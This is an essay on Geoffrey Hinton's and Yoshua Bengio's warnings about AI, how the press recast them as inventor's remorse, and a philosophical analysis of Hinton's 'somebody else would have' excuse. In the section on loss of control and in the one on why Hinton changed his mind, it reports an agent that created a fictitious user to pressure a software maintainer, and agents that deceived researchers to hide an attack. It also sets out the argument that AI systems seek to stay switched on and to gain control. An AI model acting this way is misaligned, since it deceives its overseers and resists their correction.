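# Regret and Oppenheimer comparisons in the public story of deep learning's pioneers

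## The pioneers and the interviews of May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. In May 2023 both warned publicly that AI might one day escape human control, and spoke with some unease about their part in building it. Since then, newspapers and broadcasters have often told this as a remorseful-inventor story, in which the maker of a technology regrets having made it and warns everyone else. They have also compared the two, Hinton above all, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

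### Neural networks and the three pioneers

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun made their names with neural networks. A neural network is a computer simulation of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. When the network gives an answer for an example, such as a photograph of a cat, the program measures the error and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes ∂E/∂w efficiently for all the weights by working backwards from the last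 layer to the first. After millions of these steps, the network can label photographs that were not in its training data. Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way.

Programmers write the learning procedure, and the rest comes from the data. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm in December 2024, Hinton stressed that nobody programmed the finished system and nobody knows exactly how it will work. Much of the later worry about control starts from that fact.

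For decades most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. They preferred symbolic AI, which treats intelligence as reasoning with explicit rules and facts. The National Academies' profile *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) calls Hinton's view "close to scientific heresy". Hinton remembers journals that would not print work on neural networks, and likens the field to the geologists who refused to believe in continental drift. This is the account of someone whose side won, and researchers had better reasons for doubt than prejudice. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, with one layer of trainable weights, cannot learn some very elementary distinctions, and at the time there was no established way to train deeper ones. Computers were also far too slow. According to the WNYC Studios radio programme *Geoffrey Hinton*, early networks could learn to read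 handwritten ZIP code digits, and computers have since become about a billion times faster.

Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who later co-founded OpenAI, described to Toronto Life a lab of about ten outsiders in the early 2000s, when AI research had little money and few jobs. This began to change around 2009, when computers became fast enough to train large networks on large collections of data. In 2012 Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, entered an image classification contest with AlexNet, a network they had built with Hinton, and beat the existing methods by a wide margin. Google bought the company the three had formed, and Hinton went to work for Google.

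In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton lists among his contributions the idea of representing a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units. He also says he was "involved in introducing" backpropagation, a careful phrase, since others had found versions of it earlier. With Terry Sejnowski he invented the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns by a method borrowed from statistical physics. LeCun, once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s. It applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, and banks later used it to read cheques. In the early 2000s, Bengio and colleagues in Montreal trained a network to predict the next word of a text. In 2014 he helped devise attention, which lets a network weigh which input words matter for the next output word. Today's chatbots depend on both ideas. The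 three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation quoted by the University of Toronto.

The press calls Hinton "the godfather of AI" and sometimes calls all three pioneers "godfathers". It is unclear who first used the phrase. An earlier form was "godfather of deep learning", and Hinton admits in a University of Toronto article that the title slightly embarrasses him. It fits him in that he taught or supervised many of the people who built the field, including LeCun and Sutskever. But it also suggests that AI has one father, which suits a story about one man's regret though it poorly describes how the technology came about.

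### May 2023 in order

ChatGPT had been public since November 2022. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hinton, who still worked part-time at Google, did not sign.

On Monday 1 May the New York Times published an interview by Cade Metz in which Hinton, then 75, explained why he was leaving Google, where he had been a vice president and engineering fellow. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* summarises his reason as a wish to voice personal concerns about the threat AI poses to society. He also expressed a qualified regret about his work. Within hours he corrected the story on Twitter, in a message that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reprinted. He wrote that Metz implied he had left in order to criticise Google, but that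 he had in fact left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a radio programme broadcast after his departure, includes a clip in which he used the expression "blow the whistle" for what he had done, a slightly odd choice given that he had no complaint against his employer.

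Early coverage also varied in how it described Hinton's warning. On 1 May Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. Two days later, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he spoke of a threat to humanity's survival once "smart things can outsmart us". Fortune (2023) began its report on that talk by pointing out that the scientists who had laid AI's foundations were warning of its dangers but did not agree on what they were.

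On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio both signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The next day the BBC ran an interview with Bengio under a headline about how he felt about his life's work. In it, he asked governments to register and audit the companies that build powerful AI.

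LeCun did not sign. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says LeCun believes that people will always be in control because they build these systems and will build them to be obedient. So one of the three men who shared the Turing Award does not feel this alarm at all, and he does not obviously fit a story about inventors troubled by their invention.

### Misuse, loss of control and present harms

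Three different things go by the name of AI risk in this coverage, and it matters which of them a speaker has in mind.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI as a tool, while still in charge of it. Hinton's examples in December 2024 included fake videos made to corrupt elections, engineered viruses, and phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. He said phishing attacks had gone up 1,200% in the previous year, probably in large part because of language models, though he gave no source for the figure.

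Loss of control is the risk that AI systems more capable than people pursue goals that people cannot correct. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a small example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When the software's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second, fictitious user to argue that the request was reasonable. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told the story to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton fears systems so far ahead of their supervisors that nobody could find out what they had done and stop it, as people could in this test.

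Present harms are the damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance or worse working conditions. Hinton gives the example of a model trained on past parole decisions. If white prisoners got parole and black prisoners were refused in those records, the model will recommend the same. He says he worries about this less than other people do, because engineers can freeze a network's weights and measure its bias, whereas people change their behaviour when they know they are being measured. He would aim for systems that discriminate much less than the ones they replace.

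These kinds of risk overlap. Phishing, for example, is misuse that is already happening. Hinton groups job losses and biased systems with misuse as short-term risks, which he calls "very important and very urgent", and treats a machine takeover as a separate, longer-term problem. A headline that says only that he fears AI leaves out these distinctions.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Before 2023, Hinton held two reassuring beliefs. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was a long way off, so researchers could worry about it later. He and his peers also assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than humans, as he recalled at the Toronto event in November 2026. His two main reasons for concern roughly counter these beliefs, in the same order.

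The argument about timing rests on a difference between digital networks and brains. Hinton told The New Yorker that AI systems can pass knowledge to one another much better than people can. Engineers make a thousand identical copies of a network and give each a different part of the training data. The training program works out how each copy's weights should change, averages the changes and applies the average to every copy, so each copy gains from all of the data after processing only a thousandth of it. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. The connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another, so a teacher has to put knowledge into sentences and hope that the student rebuilds it. A sentence of English carries roughly a hundred bits of information, while a network with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, comes to 1.6 trillion bits, and its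 copies can exchange updates to all the weights in a single round.

This is a good reason to think that digital systems can learn more than any one person, and perhaps sooner than Hinton had expected. In December 2024 he gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in four to 19 years. But a system's ability to learn more than any one person is no reason to think it would be dangerous, since a library also holds more than any one person knows.

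The argument for danger is about subgoals, and it is older than Hinton's change of mind (the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version in 2008). To reach a goal, a capable system has to break it into smaller ones, as a traveller who wants to be in Paris first has to get to the airport. Some subgoals help with nearly any goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful, and so is having more control over money, computers or people. A system that is good at planning may therefore come to seek control even if nobody asked it to and it has no malice or ambition.

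*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's September 2026 account of his favourite example, a system given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in and did not mean this. Greater intelligence would therefore remove the crudest version of the danger, but Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. He pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw. They worked out how to collaborate, and they deceived the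 human researchers to hide what they had done. The incident is decent evidence that agents adopt deception as a means, but it does not settle whether they would go on to seek control because it is useful across many tasks, as the argument about extinction requires.

The main disagreement is over what such systems would care about. Hinton grants that people might be safer with a more intelligent system if its chief concern were their well-being, but he says that today's systems lack that concern and have only the goals someone gives them. LeCun thinks engineers can build in obedience. Hinton answers that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only good one he knows is a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to bring about. He is uncertain of the outcome, and in 2024 he called people crazy if they were sure either that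 all would be well or that machines would take over.

### The story in late 2026

Hinton's standing has grown since he left Google. On 8 October 2024 he and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that the prize committee, as quoted by The Varsity (2025), called foundational to machine learning with artificial neural networks. On 16 September 2026 he briefed US senators behind closed doors at Bernie Sanders's invitation; Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as the other speakers. Afterwards he gave Congress "maybe a year" to regulate, a remark that International Business Times headlined *The 'Godfather of AI' Warns Time Is Running Out For Congress* (2026). In October he told the Guardian that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple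 of years to adapt. On the day the interview appeared, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November he told Channel 4 News that he saw a significant chance of AI exterminating mankind.

Some of this coverage appeals to the audience's trust in the man giving the warning. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, wonders why anyone would not listen to a person who has devoted his life to the science. Field presents Hinton's remark about his old assumptions as a confession and "a sobering admission about his life's work". One claim about the remorseful-inventor story is that a warning becomes more credible when it comes from someone who made the technology, once believed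 the opposite and gains nothing by giving the warning.

Opponents can also attack Hinton himself. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and Hinton had to defend his record as well as his reasons. The other claim is that the story turns AI risk into a drama about one man's conscience, which distracts people from the arguments about copies and subgoals and from harms that don't involve a famous inventor's feelings, such as those of the parole model.

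## What Hinton says he regrets, and whether his excuse holds

Both claims about the story assume that Hinton regrets something. He has discussed this several times since 2023, and his own words are more guarded than most of what journalists have written about them.

### His statements from 2023 to 2026

The public story of Hinton's regret began on 1 May 2023, when Cade Metz wrote in the New York Times that a part of Hinton, by Hinton's own account, now regretted his life's work. Metz was paraphrasing, so a reader can't tell whether Hinton chose the word "regret" or accepted it when Metz suggested it. Metz then quoted Hinton as saying he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Fortune reprinted the quotation the same day but left "a part of him" out of its paraphrase. Hinton probably has some doubts about his defence, since he calls it an excuse,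 and a normal one.

In November 2023 Joshua Rothman, who had just profiled Hinton for The New Yorker, said on a WNYC Studios programme that Hinton "doesn't regret what he did". This too is a journalist's summary, and it is close to the opposite of Metz's. The programme also played part of their conversation, in which Rothman asked, on behalf of an ordinary person who sees no need for artificial intelligence, why people don't just unplug it. Hinton replied that it was "not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this". He compared AI with fossil fuels, saying that people would have been far more primitive without them but that they may not have been worth the risk. He then said that nobody was going to stop, because countries compete and the technology is so useful.

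Two statements from Nobel week in Stockholm in December 2024 are easier to assess because they are mostly in Hinton's own words. On 6 December an interviewer asked what he could have done differently in his career. According to the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he answered that he would like to have been concerned about the existential threat sooner. He added that Alan Turing had seen the problem in the early 1950s and spent about one sentence on it.

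At a press conference the next day, he denied having any guilty regret. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), a Canadian Press report, paraphrases his definition of guilty regret as what people feel when they did something they knew at the time they shouldn't do. It then quotes him directly. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said, adding that it might have been unfortunate, since superintelligence was coming faster than he had thought, and that he wished he had thought about safety earlier. The report opens by stating that Hinton doesn't regret the work, which is a broader claim than his denial of guilty regret.

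Hinton gave his fullest answer at a conference on 8 December 2025, when Jany Hejuan Zhao, the publisher of Barron's China, asked whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into such a dangerous situation. According to TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025), he said that while he was helping to develop AI he had thought it would be mainly good, for productivity, health care and education, and "I wasn't very aware of the risks". He said he would do the same thing again with the same knowledge. But AI was coming faster than expected, and people might not have enough time to work out how to coexist with it, so "in that sense, I regret a bit that". He then played down his own importance, saying that the media love a story in which one person did something, and that in science this is nearly always nonsense. He said things would have taken much longer without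 Newton or Einstein, but that the delay without him might have been "a week or two".

In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao calls the feeling that Hinton does admit to "hindsight regret." "Outcome regret" is perhaps a better name, since he regrets how things are turning out.

In his most recent statement, made in an interview with the Guardian, Hinton said that people might have been better off never developing AI. TechRadar used the remark as the headline of its 4 November 2026 article, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. Its summary adds that Hinton thinks there is still time.

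### Wrongdoing, a bad outcome and making the difference

A person who regrets their work may believe that they acted wrongly given what they knew, that the result is bad or could become so, or that the result would have been better if they had stayed out of it. Someone can hold any of these beliefs without the others, and Hinton takes a different position on each.

Hinton denies that he acted wrongly in every recorded comment on the question. He also says he would do the same again in the same circumstances with the same knowledge, which is little more than a repetition of the denial. He doesn't say in either case what he would have done if he had known in 1986 what he knows now.

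Hinton's denial depends on how much he knew. He told Metz that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and Rothman reports that in earlier decades his guess was more like a hundred years. These estimates are good evidence that he wasn't hiding a fear. But "I wasn't very aware" is weaker than "I was unaware", and people used to ask him how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He would answer by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems. He thought it was too early for the question to matter, which would have been sensible if the danger really had been a century off.

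Hinton leaves open whether the outcome is bad. All his statements about it contain "might" or "may", except his 2025 remark that it was "very unfortunate" how fast AI was coming, which is a complaint about speed. On 20 November 2026 Kennedy quoted him as saying that people could still do a lot to prevent extinction but were putting in nowhere near enough effort. Someone who thinks the outcome is still undecided can fully regret only the chance that it will be bad.

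He comes very close to denying that his work made the difference. He obviously meant a week or two as next to nothing, and he concluded that he doesn't feel "that guilty" because his choosing other work wouldn't have changed much. This is a little at odds with what he had told Zhao a moment before. If he did nothing wrong by his own standards, he has no guilt to reduce by pointing out how small his contribution was. He is offering two separate defences, ignorance and replaceability, and he had offered Metz only the second in 2023.

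Hinton's position on regret has changed mostly in its wording since then. His 2026 remark to the Guardian was close to what he had granted to Rothman in 2023, but in 2023 he called it a reasonable thing for people to say, and in 2026 he said himself that it might be true. The distinction between kinds of regret appeared in 2024 and is compatible with everything before it, including Metz's paraphrase, since part of him could regret the outcome while the rest felt no guilt. The new elements are his wish that he had thought about safety sooner, which concerns something he failed to do, and the number of weeks, which made his stock excuse a claim that people can examine.

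### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper. The Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, truthfully, that if he turns the job down somebody else will take it. Glover's first reaction is that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant, since there would always have been another applicant for those jobs. But he also finds the argument very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he is inclined to do.

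Glover distinguishes the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a tiny one, and the replies to them are different. Hinton has made both claims. He has said "somebody else would have," which means that his absence would have changed nothing, and "a week or two," which means that it would have changed very little.

Some differences look tiny only because of what people compare them with. A donation that saves one person from a famine can seem pointless because it leaves the famine almost exactly as it was, though in any other setting people would think that saving a life mattered a great deal. Glover calls this mistake a "size illusion", according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper. Two weeks is very little compared with the half-century that neural networks took to succeed, but whether it is little in itself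 depends on what could happen in that time.

Other differences are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines a village where 100 people sit down to lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one bowl. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he harmed nobody, but the villagers still lose all 10,000 beans. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice still counts as its fraction of the total, which he calls the principle of divisibility. The principle doesn't apply to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections, where a vote that doesn't decide the result has no share in deciding it.

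This reply works against a bandit, but it works against Hinton only if scientists' contributions add up the way stolen beans do.

### Five hundred researchers and two weeks each

Suppose that 500 researchers built deep learning, and that each can truthfully say what Hinton said, that without them it would have arrived two weeks later. If their effects add, the group sped up the field by 1,000 weeks, or a little over 19 years, and without them ChatGPT would have come out around the beginning of 2042. The group made an enormous difference even though no one in it made much. If there was something wrong with speeding up the field, the divisibility principle makes each researcher responsible for 1/500 of it, or two weeks of the speedup.

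But the effects of different people don't usually add. "A week or two" describes Hinton's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, explains the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon hadn't taken the job, another would probably have performed most of them, so the surgeon's own contribution is much smaller than 100 lives. If there were no surgeons at all, the patients would die, and the number of deaths would be far larger than the sum of the surgeons' separate contributions, because each contribution is small only when other surgeons are there to do the work.

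Suppose two labs are each a month from the same discovery, and without it the field would stand still for ten years. Removing one lab would cause roughly no delay, but removing both would cause a delay of ten years. Measured this way, the labs' separate contributions add up to roughly nothing, even though their joint contribution is a decade.

Measuring people's contributions by what would have happened without them can also give them too much credit. Hinton told his Nobel interviewer that he wouldn't have had the theory of Boltzmann machines without talking to Terry Sejnowski, and that Sejnowski wouldn't have had it without him. If the theory brought the field forward by a month, removing either man would have delayed the field by a month. Their contributions therefore add up to two months, though the field gained only one.

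The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If A achieves v(A) alone, B achieves v(B) alone and together they achieve v(A,B), A's share is ½·v(A) + ½·[v(A,B) − v(B)]. For the two labs this is ½·10 + ½·(10 − 10) = 5 years each. For Hinton and Sejnowski it is ½·0 + ½·(1 − 0), or half a month each. By this method a researcher can have a large share of the credit or blame even if the field would have made the same progress without them.

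But the Shapley value is a rule for sharing, and it doesn't tell a young scientist what will happen if they refuse to join. That depends on the counterfactual, which is more complicated than the surgeon example suggests. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, starts from the simple view that a person's effect is the difference between them and their replacement. He then points out that the replacement left another post, which a third person filled, and so on down a chain, and that the true effect includes every step. The person who stays out would also do other work. Hinton describes himself as really a psychologist trying to understand how the brain works, so without artificial networks he might have worked more on real ones.

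If 500 researchers each truthfully put their own effect at "a week or two", their joint effect could therefore be 19 years, or less, or much more. More seems most likely for the recent past, when the field was crowded and most researchers had several others close behind them. In that case, each person's effect is small largely because the other 499 were there, and all of them could offer the same excuse.

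Glover doesn't think we can answer the excuse by asking what would have happened if everyone had refused. His reason, borrowed from the philosopher David Lyons, is that the question has to describe the act properly. The weapons scientist is deciding whether to take a job that an equally good applicant will otherwise take, not whether all scientists should take such jobs. If everyone in exactly that position accepts, the result is the same as before. Following a version of the test that ignores what other people will really do can be disastrous. Glover's example is a country in a nuclear stand-off that disarms because it would be good if all countries did, and is destroyed. Similarly, the 19 years apply to the group as a whole, and Hinton could never have prevented them on his own.

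### How replaceable was Hinton?

People seem to consider how replaceable someone was when they assign blame. *If not me, then who?*, a psychology paper, models this as a simulation in which people imagine someone else in the person's place and ask how likely the outcome is to have been different. The model predicts that they hold a person more responsible the harder that person was to replace. Hinton's excuse may well matter to his listeners, then, but its strength depends largely on whether he really was replaceable.

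Several facts support him. Other researchers had found versions of backpropagation before he worked on it. Neural networks succeeded when computers became fast enough, and he had little to do with making them faster. A year before the breakthrough of 2012, a group in Switzerland that included Jürgen Schmidhuber had won a contest in recognising traffic signs, using a similar kind of network on the same kind of graphics chips. If Hinton had retired in 2010, deep learning would probably have arrived at nearly the same time.

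The earlier decades look different, because most AI researchers had dismissed neural networks. Hinton said in Stockholm that to work in such a field, you have to be confident you are right when everybody else tells you that you are wrong, and that he was very good at ignoring other people. Glover's weapons scientist is replaceable because other applicants want the job, but nobody was waiting to take over a line of work that journals refused to publish.

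His Nobel lecture, as CKPG Today reports it, also makes a larger claim for his work than he made to Zhao a year later. Hinton said that between 2006 and 2011, students in his lab and in those of Bengio and LeCun used Boltzmann machines to prepare deep networks for training. By 2009 two of his students had a system that recognised fragments of speech slightly better than the best existing methods, which changed speech researchers' minds. Engineers no longer use the machines in the same way, but by his account they took the field from thinking that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could. That contribution seems larger than a week or two of progress, but two other labs were doing the same thing, so the lecture also gives some support to his more modest account.

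One problem with the excuse is that it treats a career as one act. Hinton stuck with neural networks through the 1980s and 1990s, trained students, helped to build AlexNet, and sold a company to Google for $44 million. Other people could have done some of these things almost at once. The teaching is harder to replace, because its effects grow. Glover calls such effects spirals. A small party that gains a few votes, for example, looks more like a winner and so gains more. A despised research field with about ten people in a lab is in much the same position, because one professor who stays makes it easier for students to join, and those students make it easier for the next ones. Nobody can measure how much later the field would have developed if Hinton had dropped out in 1985, but "a week or two" looks too low, and a year or more would not be surprising.

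### What a faster arrival costs

The number of weeks matters because Hinton's regret is about time. He told Zhao that there might not be enough time to work out how to coexist with AI, and speeding up the field would leave less of it.

The size of the harm depends on whether superintelligence arrives before anyone discovers how to control it. If the discovery is equally likely to come at any point from ten years before the arrival to ten years after, the chance that it comes too late is 50%. Moving the arrival two weeks earlier, without changing when the discovery comes, puts 14 of the 7,305 days in that range after the arrival instead of before it. The chance rises by 0.19 percentage points, to about 50.2%. If coming too late meant that everyone died, that increase would amount to about 15 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The figures are invented and the assumption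 about death is the worst one available, but they show how Glover's size illusion could work here, since two weeks can be negligible in the history of a technology and still be a serious loss.

The calculation leaves the date of the discovery fixed, which is probably wrong. Much of what safety researchers do now would have been impossible before large language models existed. Hinton told his Nobel interviewer that most people don't think about the problem until it gets close. If he is right, a speed-up in 1986 mostly brought forward both the problem and people's concern about it, and left about as much time between them. If each week of speed-up brings safety work forward by some fraction k of a week, the time lost is 1 − k weeks. For Hinton's early research, k may be close to 1. It is likely to be much lower for work that speeds up AI now, because people are already concerned and what matters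 is the time remaining.

A faster arrival has benefits too. If AI turns out as Hinton once expected, two extra weeks of better medicine would save lives, and the benefits could outweigh the harm. All of this helps his case much more than the claim that he was replaceable, because even if his work in the 1980s brought deep learning forward by years, it may have taken very little time away from the people now trying to make it safe.

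### Other effects, and clean hands

Glover's main answer to "somebody else will do it" is that two people who might take the same job are rarely alike in every other respect. A scientist who worries about weapons and turns the job down can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. By refusing on principle, he slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works slowly on purpose, the habit of pretending may spread to the rest of his life. Glover accepts that these effects could be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, and that the excuse might then succeed. But he adds that if someone as prominent as the philosopher Bertrand Russell had refused to go along with a wrong, it could have mattered enormously.

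In 1985 Hinton didn't have Bertrand Russell's public standing, and a refusal to study neural networks would have puzzled the few people who noticed. Judging him by what would have happened without him also gives him some credit, since whoever replaced him might have had the same success and never warned anyone.

Many people will feel that this sort of accounting misses the point, because there are things a person should not do even if somebody else certainly will. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Anyone who accepts the principle has to reject Hinton's excuse completely, because it applies no matter how many people are waiting to take over.

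Glover himself distrusts the principle. He takes up a case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free the others if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, he avoids killing anyone, but nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover thinks people are drawn to the principle partly because they admire the character of someone who can't bring himself to shoot, and confuse this with thinking that he chose correctly.

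The principle is about knowingly taking part in something bad, so it hardly applies to most of Hinton's career if he is right about what he believed. It could apply to the months between his change of mind, which Metz dates to 2022, and his departure from Google the following spring.

### The lorry driver

Williams also described a feeling that fits neither kind of regret Hinton talks about. In his essay "Moral Luck", a lorry driver runs over a child who has darted into the road. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, specifies that the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. He has nothing to feel guilty about in Hinton's sense. Yet people would expect him to feel something that even a very upset witness would not, because only he can think "I killed a child". Williams called this feeling agent-regret. He thought that people would rightly try to talk the driver out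 of it, but would also think a little less of him if they persuaded him too easily.

Sussman asks whether such a feeling is rational, since it seems like blaming oneself without being at fault. One reply is that the driver judges what he did by his values, not his duties. He broke no rule, but he cares about children's lives and his lorry killed a child. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* connects the feeling with how people understand themselves in terms of the particular things they have done, and draws on restorative justice for ways to respond to the driver without blaming him.

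The regret Hinton expresses in his own words is closer to the passer-by's. He calls it unfortunate that superintelligence is coming so fast, and says he regrets "that". Someone who had no part in building AI could say the same. Metz's 2023 paraphrase, in which a part of Hinton regretted his life's work, is the only statement in the series with the form of agent-regret, because its object is something he did. It is also the only one without a direct quotation.

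Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done it would not help much against agent-regret, which comes from having done the thing oneself, whether or not that made a difference. Suppose a second lorry was right behind the one that killed the child and would have hit the child a moment later. The first driver then made no difference to whether the child died, but it is hard to believe that he would feel much better on learning this.

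The comparison is limited because the lorry driver has killed a child, while the catastrophe Hinton fears hasn't happened and he thinks people can still avoid it. The driver also acted alone, whereas Hinton was one of hundreds of people who developed the technology over forty years, and other people are deciding how to use it. These are better reasons for him to feel little agent-regret than the fact that someone else could have done his work.

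### Bengio's admission

Bengio has described his own past more harshly. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* is his essay about his change of mind in 2023. He writes that for most of a career that began in 1986 he gave no thought to dual use, the potential for people to use the same technology for good or bad ends, because the work was academic and its results seemed far from human abilities. He now thinks he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore dual use, and that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems.

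He could have offered the same excuse as Hinton. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he revised this to between five and 20 years. But he also reports reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that explains how an AI system's aims could differ from what people want. He understood the argument intellectually but still thought AI research was on a good path, and he kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He did care about ethics in those years. He had helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and he expected that rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons would be enough.

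Bengio says that he had reason to look into something and didn't, which is usually called negligence. This fits neither of Hinton's two kinds of regret, guilty regret and outcome regret, because Bengio didn't know he was doing anything wrong and doesn't claim that bad luck spoiled a sound decision. Hinton's wish that he had thought about safety earlier comes close, but someone can wish they had done something without having been at fault for not doing it.

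Whether Hinton or Bengio judges better depends on the decade. In 1986, when a network that could read handwritten digits was an achievement, a researcher studying how to control superhuman machines would have had nothing to work with, and Hinton seems right to judge himself innocent. By the late 2010s, the arguments about controlling such machines were in print, networks were improving every year, and the pioneers were the people best placed to notice. Bengio's judgment is more convincing for those years, and it seems to apply to Hinton as well.

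Bengio does not use the argument from replacement in his essay. He writes that AI researchers, himself included, deal with the painful idea that they may have contributed to something greatly destructive by pushing the thought away or looking for "comfort in reassuring arguments". This is a fair description of what Hinton told Metz he was doing. A comforting argument can still be correct, and Hinton's probably is for much of his technical work.

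The excuse that somebody else would have done it is weakest for what Hinton does wish he had done differently, which is to have warned about the risks sooner. Many people could have improved neural networks in 2016, but he was one of the very few who could have told the field it was heading for trouble and been listened to, much like Bertrand Russell in Glover's account. He described himself to Rothman as "a latecomer to worrying about the risks" and said that other people had talked about them much more than he had. Those who warned earlier mostly lacked his standing among the people building the systems. Nobody knows whether AI researchers would have acted on a warning from him seven years earlier, but he can't say that somebody else would have given it in his place. Critics have since accused him of also staying silent when Google dismissed colleagues who had raised concerns about harms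 AI was already causing.

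## How headlines turned qualified statements into remorse

The earliest stories about the two men's regret came from Hinton's interview with the New York Times, published on 1 May 2023, and Bengio's with the BBC, published on 31 May. Many of the journalists who retold these stories worked from the printed article without speaking to either man, so they couldn't restore anything the first article had cut, and several made further cuts.

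### From "a part of him" to "who regretted"

Metz's long article had only one sentence saying that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. The Times headline was about Hinton leaving Google and warning of danger, and did not mention regret.

The same day, the technology news site The Verge put the regret in its headline, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes as "'Godfather of AI' quits Google with regrets and fears about his life's work". The article's first paragraph kept Metz's qualifier, "a part of him", but many people probably saw only the headline, because it was also the title of a popular Reddit post. The headline puts the regrets next to the resignation, so a reader could easily conclude that Hinton quit because of them. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* has an even more ambiguous headline, because on its own it could mean that he was sorry to leave Google.

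Fortune published its version, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), shortly before two that afternoon, New York time. It dropped the qualifier and, in both the headline and the first paragraph, attributed Hinton's regret to the difficulty of keeping "bad actors" from misusing the technology. Hinton had told Metz that it was hard to see how to prevent such misuse, but the Times printed this separately from the sentence about regret. Prakash ran the misuse remark and the "normal excuse" together as one continuous quotation. When Hinton explained his regret himself in 2025, he gave a different reason, that AI was coming too fast for people to learn to live with it. Even the Fortune article quotes him as saying that companies shouldn't scale the technology up until they know "whether they can control it".

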